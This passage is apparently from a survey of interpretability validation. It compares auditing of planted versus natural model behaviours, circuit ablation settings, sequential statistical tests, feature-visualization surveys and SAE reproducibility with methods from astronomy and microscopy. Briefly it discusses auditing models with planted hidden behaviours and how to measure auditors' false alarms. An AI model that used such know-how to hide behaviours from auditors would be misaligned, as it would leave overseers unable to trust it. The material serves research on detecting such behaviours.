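Researchers can avoid planting answers if they score explanations by the predictions those explanations support. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to behavior that nobody planted in ordinary language models. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. It said that the function call "randomNum(10, 2)" returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The names of the function's two parameters evidently misled the model, which made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers when they were named "max" and "min" and in 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b".

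An automated system finds such oddities in real conversations and tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt for each. The researchers turn each result into a claim that the edit would change the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it did so by 15 points or less. With 30 answers to each version of the prompt, the standard error of a difference is at most about 13 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a 50-point change.

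A second AI model, the predictor, reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that each claim is true. If an interpretability tool explains the behaviour, access to the tool should improve these estimates. Karvonen and colleagues tried activation oracles, SAEs and a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. None of them made the estimates better than those based on the conversation alone. This held for both models under study and for predictors from three companies.

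The tools usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The tool that writes sentences explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the true claims. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why such tools do better on model organisms. A planted behaviour can appear in the activations as a subject that the prompt never mentioned, and an investigator only has to notice that it doesn't belong. When the cause is already in the prompt, the investigator also has to connect it to the behaviour.

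This is the best available evidence that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones, but it has limits. The predictor could not intervene on the model, since that would amount to running the experiment it was supposed to predict, so the result doesn't cover methods that intervene. Nobody knows how accurate a perfect predictor could be. The test covers only behaviours whose cause someone can edit out of a prompt, and in those cases an investigator could simply make the edit. A correct prediction about parameter names would show that an explanation is useful, but not that it describes the model's internal computation.

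### Why a planted behaviour differs from a simulated source

An astronomer who simulates a source chooses a sky $x$ and calculates the data as

$$V = A(x) + n$$

where $A$ describes how the array samples the sky and $n$ is the noise. Astronomers know $A$ from physics and from the positions of the telescopes, and it is the same for an invented ring as for a real one. The simulated data are unrealistic only to the extent that the invented sky or the description of the array and its noise is wrong.

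Researchers who plant a behaviour work in the opposite direction, starting with the behaviour and finding weights that produce it. This is also an ill-posed inverse problem, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. The training method determines which set they get, much as the regularizer determined whether the answer was (5, 5) or (10, 0) in the two-pixel example. So models can behave nearly the same but differ greatly in how readable they are, as the Lottery's models did. Testing a tool on models trained in only one way therefore partly tests how well it handles that method's prior.

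The EHT's astronomers chose test sources that reproduced a conspicuous pattern in the M87 data, so that the pattern could not reveal a source's shape. An equally fair planted behaviour would have to resemble a natural one in everything an auditor can measure except what the auditor is meant to find. That includes how often the behaviour appears, how capable the model is, how the model writes, and how far its average activations have shifted. Researchers have few confirmed natural hidden behaviours to imitate, whereas the astronomers had real data. The cases that Karvonen and colleagues collected could supply some of the missing examples, at least for minor quirks.

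In the meantime, researchers could develop a tool on models made with many training methods, then test it on models made with a method they had held back, as the astronomers did with their shapes. The auditor should also have only the access a real auditor would have. Minder and colleagues' technique needs a copy of the model from before the planting, but Szablewski and colleagues point out that many real models have no natural counterpart for such a comparison.

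### A proposed test with some models left clean

The following design is a proposal that none of the studies above has carried out. Organizers would prepare a set of models and plant a behaviour in some of them. The rest, the clean models, would receive the same kind and amount of training on harmless material, so that auditors could not succeed merely by noticing recent training. Auditors would not know how many models were clean. For each model, they would estimate the probability that it has a hidden behaviour, and name the behaviour if they thought there was one.

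The clean models would supply the false-alarm rate that AuditBench lacks. Suppose a method detects 58 percent of planted behaviours and raises a false alarm on 20 percent of clean models. If half of all models contain such a behaviour, an alarm is correct 74 percent of the time. If only one in twenty does, an alarm is correct 13 percent of the time. An auditor therefore can't judge how seriously to take an alarm from the detection rate alone.

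A model without a planted behaviour may still have faults of its own, so an auditor who reports one has not made a mistake. Sheshadri and colleagues note that Llama's existing quirks complicate their scoring. The organizers could score each planted behaviour separately and count how often auditors name it in models that don't have it. This count would also show whether a guess such as flattery appears in most auditors' lists regardless of the model. Szablewski and colleagues did something similar when they checked how often their judges recognized one quirk in the results for another, and the rate was very low for activation oracles.

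The number of clean models matters as much as the number of planted ones. If auditors examined 30 clean models and raised no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms. That is feasible with small models and AI auditors, but probably not with human teams.

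## Varying the settings of an interpretability method

The EHT's astronomers tried almost 50,000 combinations of imaging settings on M87 before choosing any. Interpretability researchers more often use a single combination, sometimes their software's default. *Probing the Probes* (2025), for example, used a public program's default rotations, resizing and cropping for its synthetic images.

The alternative is a multiverse analysis, which *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) describes as testing a set of defensible combinations of choices to see whether a result holds up. Most evidence on how much such choices matter for neural networks comes from research on circuits.

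### How researchers remove the rest of the network

Researchers can ablate, or replace, the signals outside a circuit in several ways. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the ablation method, using a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit helps the model continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The researchers who found it reported that it recovered 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name.

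That figure depended on several choices. The score rose when Miller and colleagues replaced signals on individual connections instead of the whole output of a component. It fell when they used signals from another prompt instead of average signals, and when they replaced signals at every word position instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent or below zero.

Even the order of the arithmetic can change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model scores the right name 1 point above the wrong one on one prompt and 4 points above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 2 and 3. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 100 percent, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 200 and 75, gives 137.5 percent.

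Miller and colleagues also examined the compiled Tracr network that calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections supplies an attention head with each character's position, which is the same for every text. The connection therefore seems unnecessary when its signals are swapped for those from another text, but it seems essential when they are replaced with zeros, which removes the position information. Three search algorithms that relied on swapping could not fully recover the circuit when it was defined with zeros, but all three recovered it perfectly when the definition also used swapping.

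Choosing an ablation therefore partly means choosing which question to ask, in this case by deciding whether working out a character's position counts as part of the task. Anyone who surveys settings has to separate these choices from ones that should make no difference, because circuits found by asking different questions need not match. The astronomers had less of this problem, since they were trying to recover the same sky with every setting.

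### A survey of 15,840 combinations

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a large survey of this kind on the same model and task. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent auditors with the same software would describe the model in compatible ways, as European rules on technical documentation would seem to require. The survey used a grid of search objectives, ablation methods, sources of replacement signals, scoring metrics, size thresholds, prompt wordings and random seeds. Every value came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan in advance.

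Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. The statements differed for 73.2 percent of pairs. The most common statement, at 41.1 percent, was that the circuit was large and mainly in the early layers. The next, at 28.5 percent, was that it was small and mainly in the late layers. Holding the scoring metric constant, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4 percent.

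Much of the disagreement came from differences in size, since the circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, 27.1 percent of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Random circuits disagreed in 38.2 percent of pairs, so chance does not explain all of the agreement between the circuits that the searches found.

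Unlike the astronomers, who first tested their settings on known shapes, Mahale did not first test the settings on networks with known circuits. The disagreement is therefore probably larger than it would be among good settings. Selecting settings this way removed most of the disagreement about the ring in one program's images of Sagittarius A\*. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size were right on about 51 percent of examples. A stricter acceptance test would have removed them. The 73 percent is still relevant to audits because nobody currently requires auditors to use tested settings, but it comes from one small model and one task.

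Two different circuit diagrams can also describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits looked specialized for common or rare words. But connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others, and a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to use two separate mechanisms, which the tests distinguished.

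Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable in this way, because the examples that two circuits got right overlapped barely more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.015). The two results are compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search algorithm the same while Mahale varied nearly everything. A survey should therefore compare what the circuits do as well as which connections they contain.

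### Agreement created by a tie-breaking rule

Sheng and Fu (2026) found in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that a default setting can also create agreement. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs and compared an ordinary version with one whose training forced 75 percent of the weights to zero. For each version, they listed the ten attention heads that mattered most to the circuit, then measured the overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

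The average overlap on problems that both versions solved was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had equal scores, and the software had broken ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were unchanged.

High overlap can also be close to chance. Repeated extractions from the same sparse network had overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80 between their main groups of connections, compared with 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size.

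Some conclusions were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked three ways of starting the networks' final training by the size of the resulting circuits, and got the same order when they repeated the extraction or represented attention heads differently. They recommend reporting the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline along with the extraction settings.

### Every explanation of a very small network

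If different settings give different results, the usual criteria may not be enough to decide which is right, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit.

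They began by deleting every possible combination of parts and keeping the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neuron's activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They then worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry out its steps. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They tested two algorithms by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the neurons with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

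This is non-identifiability, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

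XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few cases to account for. Richer tasks may rule out more explanations, and the counts did fall when the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to four. But when they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The experiments show that the criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, but they can't show how many explanations a large language model has.

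Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report a similar pattern in a language model with about a billion parameters. They tried seven combinations of settings on a task about completing a range of years. Six of the resulting circuits had almost the same error rate, 19 or 20 percent, yet two of the six had an overlap of less than 0.1 with the most typical circuit. They caution that such instability does not prove non-identifiability, since approximations and limited data can also cause it. Better estimates would reduce those two problems but not non-identifiability.

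### Keeping error rates valid while the search continues

Analysts usually check results as they come in, adjust the circuit and test again. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that ordinary p-values can lose their guaranteed limit on false alarms when earlier results decide whether testing continues. An analyst who checks five times at equal intervals, and stops at the first p-value below the 5 percent threshold, will have a false-alarm rate of about 14 percent.

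Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a remedy. The analyst first states exactly which average the claim is about, including the population of inputs and the kinds of intervention. Each test then gives a score $B_t$ between 0 and 1. To rule out a possible value $m$ for the true average, the analyst makes imaginary bets against it, starting with a capital of 1:

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_t\,(B_t - m)\bigr)$$

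The stake $\lambda_t$ may depend on earlier results but not on the current one. If $m$ is the true average, every bet is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check the capital after every test and reject $m$ as soon as it reaches 20.

Suppose an analyst wants to show that a circuit scores above 0.9 on average, and the circuit scores a perfect 1 on every test. With Asiaee's largest stake, 0.5, each test multiplies the capital by 1.05, so the analyst needs 62 tests to reach a capital of 20 and rule out an average of 0.9. If the circuit is the best of 100 candidates, the simplest correction divides the allowed error by 100. The capital then has to reach 2,000, which takes 156 perfect tests.

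On the GPT-2 task with the two names, Asiaee needed 102 tests to establish that a 13-head circuit restores at least 90 percent of the model's behaviour on average. An older, more conservative formula required 1,875 tests. Analysts may also oversample the interventions they expect to expose failures, if they weight the results to correct for it.

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) deal with candidates that an analyst thinks of during the search. They divide the allowed error among candidates in the order in which the search proposes them, and count only evidence collected after each proposal. The guarantee then holds however the search worked. They compared this method with the common practice of scoring every candidate on one batch of prompts. With 100 prompts, the common practice accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 percent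 of the time, while their method accepted none in 3,600 trials. Claims close to the threshold take many tests to establish, since halving the distance to it roughly quadruples the number needed.

These methods control sampling error for a question the analyst has already chosen. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a simplified version of a digit classifier matched the original on about 98 percent of tests when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, and on 56 percent when the chance was 50 percent. An analyst could attach a valid margin of error to either figure and still mislead readers by reporting only that one.

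### A proposed survey for one feature visualization

No published study seems to have done a survey like the EHT's for feature visualization. The design in this section is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

Researchers already know of many settings that affect these pictures. Görgün and colleagues compare different strengths of two penalties for units inside ResNet50. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the step size and the stopping rule are choices too. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), the researchers made the image 3.5 times larger and ran five times as many steps, and got detailed objects spread over a grey background. A modest grid could look like this:

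| Setting | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Type of prior | Total variation, blurring at each step, learned image generator | 3 |
| Strength of the prior | Five values over a wide range | 5 |
| Largest random shift | 0, 4 or 16 pixels | 3 |
| Image width | The network's usual input size or twice that | 2 |
| Number of steps | 500 or 2,500 | 2 |

This gives 180 combinations. With three random starts for each, the survey needs 540 images per unit. It should cover the unit under study, eight units whose preferences are already known, and three units from copies of the network with random weights. The total is 6,480 images, which would take one graphics card 54 hours at 30 seconds per image.

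The astronomers rejected settings whose images of M87 fit the data badly, as measured by $\chi^2$. The closest substitute for $\chi^2$ here is the activation that the picture reaches. A setting could fail if its picture excites the unit less than, say, the fiftieth most exciting photograph does. But meaningless fine-grained noise passes this test easily, and any upper limit on the activation would be a convention. A strong prior may also fail the test even when its picture shows the right thing. The test would favour some settings for technical reasons, too. For example, *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) reduced or removed random shifts in the early layers because large shifts could not reliably produce a high activation there.

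Comparing how the network processes the picture with how it processes ordinary photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues did, would catch most of the noise. However, pictures made with priors learned from photographs may pass this test because they look realistic.

The test closest to the astronomers' method is whether a setting correctly shows what the known units respond to. Researchers could build these units by hand, for example by setting a unit's weights so that it responds to stripes at a particular angle. People who don't know what the units respond to would then describe each picture. If all eight units responded most strongly to natural objects, the test would favor settings with strong natural-image priors, which might hide an unnatural preference in the unit under study. Some of the known units should therefore respond to unnatural patterns, such as a fine checkerboard, or to either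 of two unrelated patterns.

As in the Sagittarius A\* survey, a setting should have to pass on every known unit. This rule may eliminate the learned generator altogether, even if it gives the best pictures of units that detect objects, because it can't draw a checkerboard. In that case, researchers could report separate accepted settings for each kind of unit, but they would need independent evidence about which kind they were studying. Passing would also not guarantee success on the real target, because hand-built units may be easier to visualize than trained ones.

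Before running the survey, the researchers should list the properties to look for and write code to measure them. These might include the main colour, the direction of the edges, the balance of coarse and fine detail, and whether a separate classifier detects an eye. They would then report the share of accepted pictures with each property, separately for each type of prior, and the same shares for the random-weight units. If curved edges appear in 90 percent of accepted pictures of the unit and 85 percent of pictures of the random-weight units, the curves probably come mostly from the method.

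The report should also give the rejection rate for each setting. Mahale's acceptance rule rejected almost no combinations that used one scoring metric but 78 percent of those that used another, so half of the surviving circuits came from the first metric.

Any property that persists across settings is a hypothesis that can be tested directly. For example, if the pictures keep showing curves, researchers can straighten the curves in photographs that excite the unit and see whether its response falls.

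### When every setting shares an assumption

A property can persist across settings because they all bias the picture in the same direction. The simple linear unit from earlier responds three times as strongly to a fine pattern as to a coarse one. If the penalty penalizes fine detail $r$ times as heavily as coarse detail, the picture contains the coarse and fine patterns in the proportion 1 to $3/r$, so the coarse pattern looks stronger whenever $r$ is above 3. A survey with five strengths and with $r$ set to 5, 10, 20 and 50 would produce twenty pictures, all showing the coarse pattern as stronger even though the unit prefers the fine one.

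How much persistence should count depends on how often an artifact would also persist. Suppose a real property would persist across a survey of settings 95 percent of the time. If an artifact would persist 90 percent of the time because every setting favours it, persistence multiplies the odds that the property is real by only 1.06. If the survey includes settings with different assumptions and an artifact would persist just 10 percent of the time, persistence multiplies the odds by 9.5.

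A result can also persist across settings automatically because of how the settings overlap. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes a large diagram of a model's connections with several settings and keeps the connections that survive all of them. If each setting keeps everything the next stricter one keeps, the surviving connections are the strictest setting's circuit, and the other settings add no information. With three such settings, the surviving connections matched a single setting's circuit on all 50 prompts for one model. With nine settings that pruned in different ways, they did so on 8 of the 50. Parekh notes that even then the result describes robustness only within the chosen family of settings.

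For feature visualization, the obvious remedy is to include conflicting priors, such as one that penalizes coarse detail more than fine detail. But *Agentic Path Maps* warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide real effects. An unusual prior deserves a place in the survey if it recovers the preferences of the known units. The software also limits which assumptions a survey can vary. Mahale's grid left out one defensible ablation method because the library did not include it.

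## Comparing independent halves of the data and repeated runs

A chance pattern can persist under every setting in a survey, because each setting is applied to the same data. Electron microscopists guard against this by dividing their data in two. If each half independently produces the same detail, random noise is unlikely to explain it. Researchers who study sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use a related check. They train an SAE several times from different random starts and count the features that reappear.

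### Correlating two maps at each level of detail

In cryo-EM, the microscopist randomly assigns each picture of a molecule to one of two groups and reconstructs a three-dimensional map from each group. The two maps usually match in overall shape but differ in the finest detail, where noise is stronger than signal. A single score for the whole map would hide this difference, so the software uses a Fourier transform to separate each map into striped patterns, from coarse to fine, and compares the maps one level of detail at a time.

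In three dimensions, all the patterns with about the same spatial frequency $k$ form a shell. The Fourier shell correlation (FSC) for that shell is

$$\mathrm{FSC}(k) = \frac{\sum_{q \in k} F_1(q)\,F_2^*(q)}{\sqrt{\sum_{q \in k} |F_1(q)|^2 \;\sum_{q \in k} |F_2(q)|^2}}$$

where $F_1(q)$ and $F_2(q)$ are complex numbers that give the strength and position of pattern $q$ in the two maps, and the asterisk marks a complex conjugate. If the stripes line up in both maps, the pattern adds to the sum on the top line. If the bright stripes of one map fall on the dark stripes of the other, it subtracts. For flat images the shells become rings, and Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, use this Fourier ring correlation to compare medical images with reference images.

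The FSC is close to 1 for coarse detail and falls towards 0 as the detail gets finer. Microscopists usually report the map's resolution as the level of detail at which the FSC drops below 0.143.

### Where the threshold of 0.143 comes from

The threshold can be low because the FSC compares two noisy half-maps, while the microscopist will use a less noisy map made from all the data. Peter Rosenthal and Richard Henderson proposed it in 2003 by working out what a given FSC implies about the full map.

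Suppose that in some shell the true signal has power $S$ and each half-map also contains noise of power $N$. If the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, only the signal contributes to the top line on average, and

$$\mathrm{FSC} = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

Averaging the two half-maps keeps the signal and reduces the noise power to $N/2$. The correlation between this average and a perfect, noise-free map is therefore

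$$C = \sqrt{\frac{S}{S+N/2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{FSC}}{1+\mathrm{FSC}}}$$

An FSC of 0.143 gives $\sqrt{2 \times 0.143/1.143}$, or about 0.5. The threshold of 0.143 is one seventh, rounded. At that value, the noise has six times the signal's power in each half-map and three times the signal's power in the average. The signal therefore supplies a quarter of the average's power, and the square root of a quarter is 0.5.

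The value 0.5 is a convention that Rosenthal and Henderson took from X-ray crystallography. A fixed threshold is also less reliable for shells that contain few patterns. With only 25 independent patterns, the FSC of pure noise has a standard deviation of 0.14, so noise alone would often reach the threshold.

### Keeping the halves independent

The calculation assumes that the two half-maps have only the molecule in common. This is false if software aligns both halves to the same template, because the noise in each half then averages towards that template, as in the Einstein example. In the version with two possible alignments and 10,000 pixels, if each half contains 10,000 images of pure noise, each average has a correlation of 0.62 with the template, so the two averages have a correlation of about 0.39 with each other. The formula turns this into a correlation of 0.75 with the "perfect map".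 Because the images contain no molecule, this is actually the correlation with the template.

Microscopists therefore split the images before refinement, the repeated cycle in which software aligns the images to the current map and averages them into a better one. They refine each half separately, so that neither half's map influences the alignment of the other half. Both halves often start from the same rough map, but microscopists first blur it until no fine detail is left. If the two refined maps share fine detail, that detail can't have come from the starting map.

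Agreement between the halves can still come from other steps that they share. Software normally picks the molecules out of the micrographs before the split, so both halves would contain the template imprint that Balanov and colleagues describe. The halves can also agree perfectly on a mirror image of the real molecule if the starting map has the wrong handedness, because a molecule and its mirror image produce the same collection of flat pictures when nobody knows the orientations.

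The noise substitution test of Chen and colleagues can measure how much agreement the processing itself creates. The microscopist starts substituting noise at a level of detail where the half-maps still agree well. Beyond that cut-off, the new correlation, $\mathrm{FSC}_n$, should be close to zero.

The result also gives a correction. Let $f$ be the share of a shell's power that is true signal. The remaining $1-f$ is noise, and the test has shown that noise agrees between the halves to the extent of $\mathrm{FSC}_n$. The original correlation is then $\mathrm{FSC}_t = f + (1-f)\,\mathrm{FSC}_n$, which rearranges to

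$$f = \frac{\mathrm{FSC}_t - \mathrm{FSC}_n}{1 - \mathrm{FSC}_n}$$

If the apparent correlation in a shell is 0.40 and the noise-substituted images give 0.30, the corrected value is 0.10/0.70, which is only just at the threshold even though 0.40 is well above it. The test can't detect false structure coarser than the cut-off, because the substitution doesn't change the images at those scales.

### Blurring a sharp image back

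In fluorescence microscopy, light blurs together objects less than roughly 250 nanometres apart. Some super-resolution methods get past this limit by making fluorescent molecules blink and locating each flash separately. Researchers can divide the flashes into two sets and calculate a ring correlation between them. However, one molecule may flash many times, and if its flashes fall in both sets, the sets agree partly because they contain the same molecule.

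SQUIRREL, a check that Siân Culley and colleagues published in 2018, instead compares the super-resolved image with an ordinary microscope image of the same sample. The software blurs the super-resolved image to the resolution of the ordinary one, adjusts the brightness, and maps the remaining differences. If the super-resolution method has added a false filament or removed a real one, the map usually shows an error there.

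The check can't detect errors that the blur would hide. Suppose the sample contains one bright point and the super-resolved image shows two points, each half as bright, 200 nanometres apart. After a blur 250 nanometres wide, the centre of the pair is 36 percent dimmer than the single point would be, which is easy to see. If the false pair is only 50 nanometres apart, the two blurred images differ by less than 3 percent of the peak brightness everywhere. The software also estimates the width of the blur from the images, and a slightly different width can remove some of that difference. Researchers use super-resolution to see detail this fine, which is also where a prior can alter the image most.

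An SAE's reconstruction error has the same weakness, because different sets of features can add up to nearly the same activations. Training the SAE repeatedly can reveal some of the differences between these sets.

### Features that return and features that don't

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

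SAEs store their features in no particular order, so the researchers first had to match features between SAEs. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects when the feature is present, and a decoder direction, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction. An algorithm paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity between paired directions. It did this once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

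Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For a larger SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with 86.5 percent accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other SAE was barely similar to it (cosine similarity 0.10). So an unmatched feature can still be meaningful, and a single SAE will probably miss some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model really uses.

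The overlap fell when the SAEs had more features or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. It was also higher between SAEs with a penalty on the sum of absolute values than between TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation. In a later version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) suggest that because features in a TopK SAE switch on and off suddenly, training may settle on different solutions more easily.

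### Ninety-six SAEs on one layer of GPT-2

In June 2026 Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked how often each individual feature returns. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2, again with the same data in the same order. They took one SAE as the anchor and searched the other 95 for a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with each of the anchor's features. For feature $i$ the reappearance rate is

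$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match}}{95}$$

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 other random directions would have a cosine of about 0.14.

The average rate was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Most returned either in nearly every run or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their comparison of SAE types, 52 percent of the features in this kind of SAE were stable and 10 percent were unstable.

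The average of 0.75 is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent, because the studies used different models, numbers of features and parts of the network, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to match. Both groups tried matching with and without one-to-one pairing and got nearly the same matches. The rates also vary widely between networks. For SAEs of various sizes on three language models, the share of unstable features ranged from 0.5 percent in a late layer of Gemma 2 to 47 percent in a middle layer of Pythia.

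The average stable feature was active on 0.44 percent of tokens, and the average unstable one on 0.18 percent. Labels of unstable features tended to describe spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", and 39 percent of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11 percent for stable features. Labels of stable features more often described phrases or the way words function in a sentence. Using only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88 percent accuracy.

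The researchers also switched features off and measured the effect. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable features' weaker activity. Removing stable features still did much more harm to both the reconstruction of the activations and GPT-2's next-word predictions. This is good evidence that stable features carry most of what matters on average, but much weaker evidence that an auditor can ignore the unstable ones, because a feature for a rare and dangerous behaviour would also have little effect on an average over ordinary text.

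As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent.

### Different axes for the same space

An unstable feature might be a product of noise, or it might be one of many ways to describe something real. Suppose a network uses a ten-dimensional space to represent the spelling of words. One SAE might describe this space with ten directions, and another might use the same ten after a random rotation. Each new direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.3 with each old one, so most would fail the test for a match even though both sets describe exactly the same space.

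Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. The unstable features of one SAE occupied about 59 to 65 percent of the space's dimensions, compared with 80 to 81 percent for an equal number of stable features. These figures use effective rank, which gives less weight to directions that the features barely use. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of the other SAEs. A classifier trained to recognize one SAE's unstable features by their directions worked almost as well on another SAE.

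They then built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, but the plane itself reappeared much more consistently than expected by chance.

In the experiment, crowding many features into a small space was enough to produce the pattern. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises the same way. The space of unstable features in GPT-2 is also far larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of more than 450, so its reproducibility narrows down what the network represents much less than in the artificial data. Still, anyone comparing two SAEs should compare the spaces their features span as well as the features themselves,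 or they may mistake two descriptions of the same thing for a disagreement.

Microscopists combine the two half-maps after checking them, and Gerasimov and colleagues tried something similar. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the features that recurred most often. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. Its feature labels scored somewhat better, but it did slightly worse on two tests of removing a chosen concept from the activations. Some of its features became less reproducible during that training, so the less stable directions evidently help with reconstruction.

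### The same test on a random GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, because label scores can be high even for such a network. The labels again often scored well, but the share of stable features fell sharply, and unstable features outnumbered stable ones over a wide range of cosine thresholds.

Reproducibility thus distinguished the trained network from the random one, while label scores did not. This is slightly surprising, because common words create recurring patterns even in a random network, and every SAE could in principle find them. The result suggests that the stable features in the trained GPT-2 depend on training, though it does not show that GPT-2 uses them in its computation. Comparing seeds is therefore a useful addition to any null control.

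### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

If instability is a fault, an obvious remedy is to restrict the features an SAE may learn. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Their more flexible version calculates the decoder directions $D$ as

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $C$ are representative activations, which k-means clustering finds by dividing the data into groups and averaging each group. The weights in each row of $W$ are never negative and add up to 1. The term $\Lambda$ allows a small departure from the averages. Training changes $W$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves $C$ fixed.

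On the vision network DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched features from different runs was 0.927 for this method and 0.542 for an ordinary TopK SAE. The two reconstructed the activations about equally well. Fel and colleagues credit the improvement to the geometric constraint.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes the agreement between archetypal SAE runs to their starting point. In the published code, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each decoder direction begins as one of the cluster averages. Runs that share those averages have identical decoders before training begins. They only have to stay close during training, whereas ordinary SAE runs have to converge from unrelated random starts.

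Brzozowski and Chung trained an ordinary TopK SAE starting from the same cluster averages, to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. The table's distance is one minus the average cosine between matched decoder directions, so lower values mean closer agreement. R² is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | R², DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160m | R², Pythia-160m |
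|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

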